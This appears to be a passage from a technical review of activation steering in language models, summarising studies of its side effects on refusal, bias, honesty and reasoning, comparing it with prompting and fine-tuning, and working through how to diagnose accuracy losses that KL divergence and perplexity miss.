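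### How steering one behaviour changes others

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured side effects across 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. They used five methods to make three models refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured how much the scores on all the other datasets changed, counting improvements as well as losses.

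The standard setting rejects any edit whose average KL divergence at the last token of ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1, a check that covers only the first token of the response. With this limit in place, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Scores for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement changed by more than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 on the other two models, and individual social scores fell by as much as 76 percent. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of these side effects. Removing the limit often more than doubled them, so it reduced side effects but did not prevent them.

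Applying the edit only to prompts that resemble the target usually gave a better trade-off. But even then, steering Llama away from contradicting its source text made it more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues also summarize each method by the ratio of its effect to its side effects. This ratio can be high even for edits that do very little. One method, LAT, got a ratio of 8.4 for reducing bias on Qwen, although no bias edit closed even 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Comparing methods at equal effect avoids this problem.

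Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours on each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, at five strengths. A language model judge scored every response for 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. The judge is a weak point, because blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen behaviours, although a second language model agreed with it closely.

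Side effects weren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, making the model more thorough also made it disclose uncertainty more often, but making it disclose uncertainty more often made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23 percent of the variation. A low cosine with the refusal direction was not evidence that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

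Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects with a linear model. Using only unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts activations four or five layers later, and a probe r for each behaviour. The forecast for steering vector v is the dot product of Wv and r. For the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of the change right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. W resembles a Jacobian between layers, but it describes how activations vary together in ordinary text, which may differ from how a later layer responds to an edit. Replacing Wv with the shift measured after steering helped only modestly, so most of the error came from the probes. The forecast can help choose which behaviours to test, but it is not accurate enough to replace the tests.

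### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the obvious alternative to an edit, and it is hard to beat. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. They chose each method's best strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

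Prompting scored 0.89 on average and LoRA 0.62. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its direction by training, scored 0.54. Adding a difference of means scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.17. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later got sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by selecting and labelling the features with supervision, so part of the original gap came from poor feature selection.

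*Steer Like the LLM* reports that its own method, PSR, also compares well with prompting on AxBench. PSR learns from how a prompt changes activations and varies the steering strength from token to token. Prompting remained better on IFEval, where the instructions are more complex.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including PSR, on the same two Gemma models and measured a much broader set of side effects. They averaged eleven measures of language quality, ability, safety and bias, and plotted the average against how strongly the output expressed the concept. No steering method produced stronger expression of the concept than their main prompting method without also causing more side effects.

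The table gives some of their results for the 2B model. Each number is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2. The second number in each loss column is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, for vectors built from the usual training data.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
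| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

PSR is useful to someone who needs a very strong effect and can accept less relevant answers. The difference of means has a smaller effect than prompting and does more damage. In other languages, that damage more than doubles while the effect on the concept hardly changes, so someone who tested only on prompts like those used for tuning would greatly underestimate the damage.

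Whether prompting works better than steering depends on the behaviour we ask for. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting on broad behaviours, but fell well behind as requests became more specific. *PosteriorBench* measured how far each method's responses were from those the model would write if it showed the behaviour without intervention. For Chinese characters, steering was closer than an instruction on all three models tested. On Qwen3.8-27B, its reverse KL was 14.8, compared with 28.0 for the instruction. The instruction was closer for contrastive phrasing on both Qwen models.

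There is less evidence on fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompts. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts in both AxBench and the tests by Yang and colleagues, because it takes a lot of computation.

None of the methods in AxBench, *SteeringSafety* or Yang and colleagues' tests uses the network's Jacobian or Fisher matrix to choose the edit. The closest is ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a learned score. It improved the overall score on the 2B model by less than 0.1, but its gradient doesn't pass through the later layers, so this result is weak evidence about methods such as FishBack. FishBack itself was compared with five other steering methods, but not with prompting.

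### When KL and perplexity look fine but accuracy falls

Suppose an edit has a predicted KL divergence of 0.0005 per token on general text and leaves perplexity at 8.0, but lowers accuracy on mathematics problems from 82 to 75 percent.

If the edited model solves fewer problems, we should first check whether chance could explain the drop. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, it fails 15 it used to solve and solves 8 it used to fail. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With 150 lost and 80 gained out of 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. We should then read the answers to the lost problems, because the model may still find the right number but write it in a form the grader doesn't recognise, or reach the output limit before giving it.

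If the loss is real, a few decisive tokens could be causing it. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one choice between a plus and a minus sign, and the edit lowers the probability of the correct sign from 0.55 to 0.45. The KL divergence at that token is 0.02, which averages out to 0.00004 over the solution. Perplexity on this solution would rise only from 8.000 to about 8.003, but a model that always writes its most likely token would now get the answer wrong. A net loss of seven problems per hundred in this way would explain the drop.

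Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens and any mistake ruins it. A 0.05 percent chance of a mistake at each token gives 82 percent accuracy, and a 0.072 percent chance gives 75 percent. If we count only whether each token is a mistake, the KL divergence is again about 0.00004 per token.

The prediction may not cover the right prompts. If one text in a hundred contains mathematics, an edit that causes a divergence of 0.05 on those texts and none elsewhere has an average divergence of 0.0005. The prediction might also be wrong for the texts it does cover.

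We would start by measuring the actual KL divergence on both the general text and the mathematics solutions, which takes one pass per text through each model. If it is large only on the mathematics, the measured set was too narrow. If it is also well above the prediction on general text, either the edit is too large for the local approximation or the estimate of G is poor.

If both values are small, we can take the problems the edited model no longer solves and find the first token where its solution differs from the original model's. We replace that token with the original one and let the edited model continue. If most answers become correct, single decisive tokens caused the loss. If new mistakes keep appearing later in the solution, errors are accumulating, and the loss should also grow with solution length. At the error rates above, the loss would be about 2 points for 100-token solutions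 and 7 for 400-token ones.

To choose a remedy, we then test edits along random directions with the same measured KL divergence. If these also lower accuracy by seven points, the task is easily disrupted and the edit has to be smaller. If they don't, the problem lies in the chosen direction, and we can add the affected tokens to the penalty and compute a new direction. We shouldn't use the edit for mathematics, even if its KL divergence is very low, until one of these changes restores accuracy on fresh problems.
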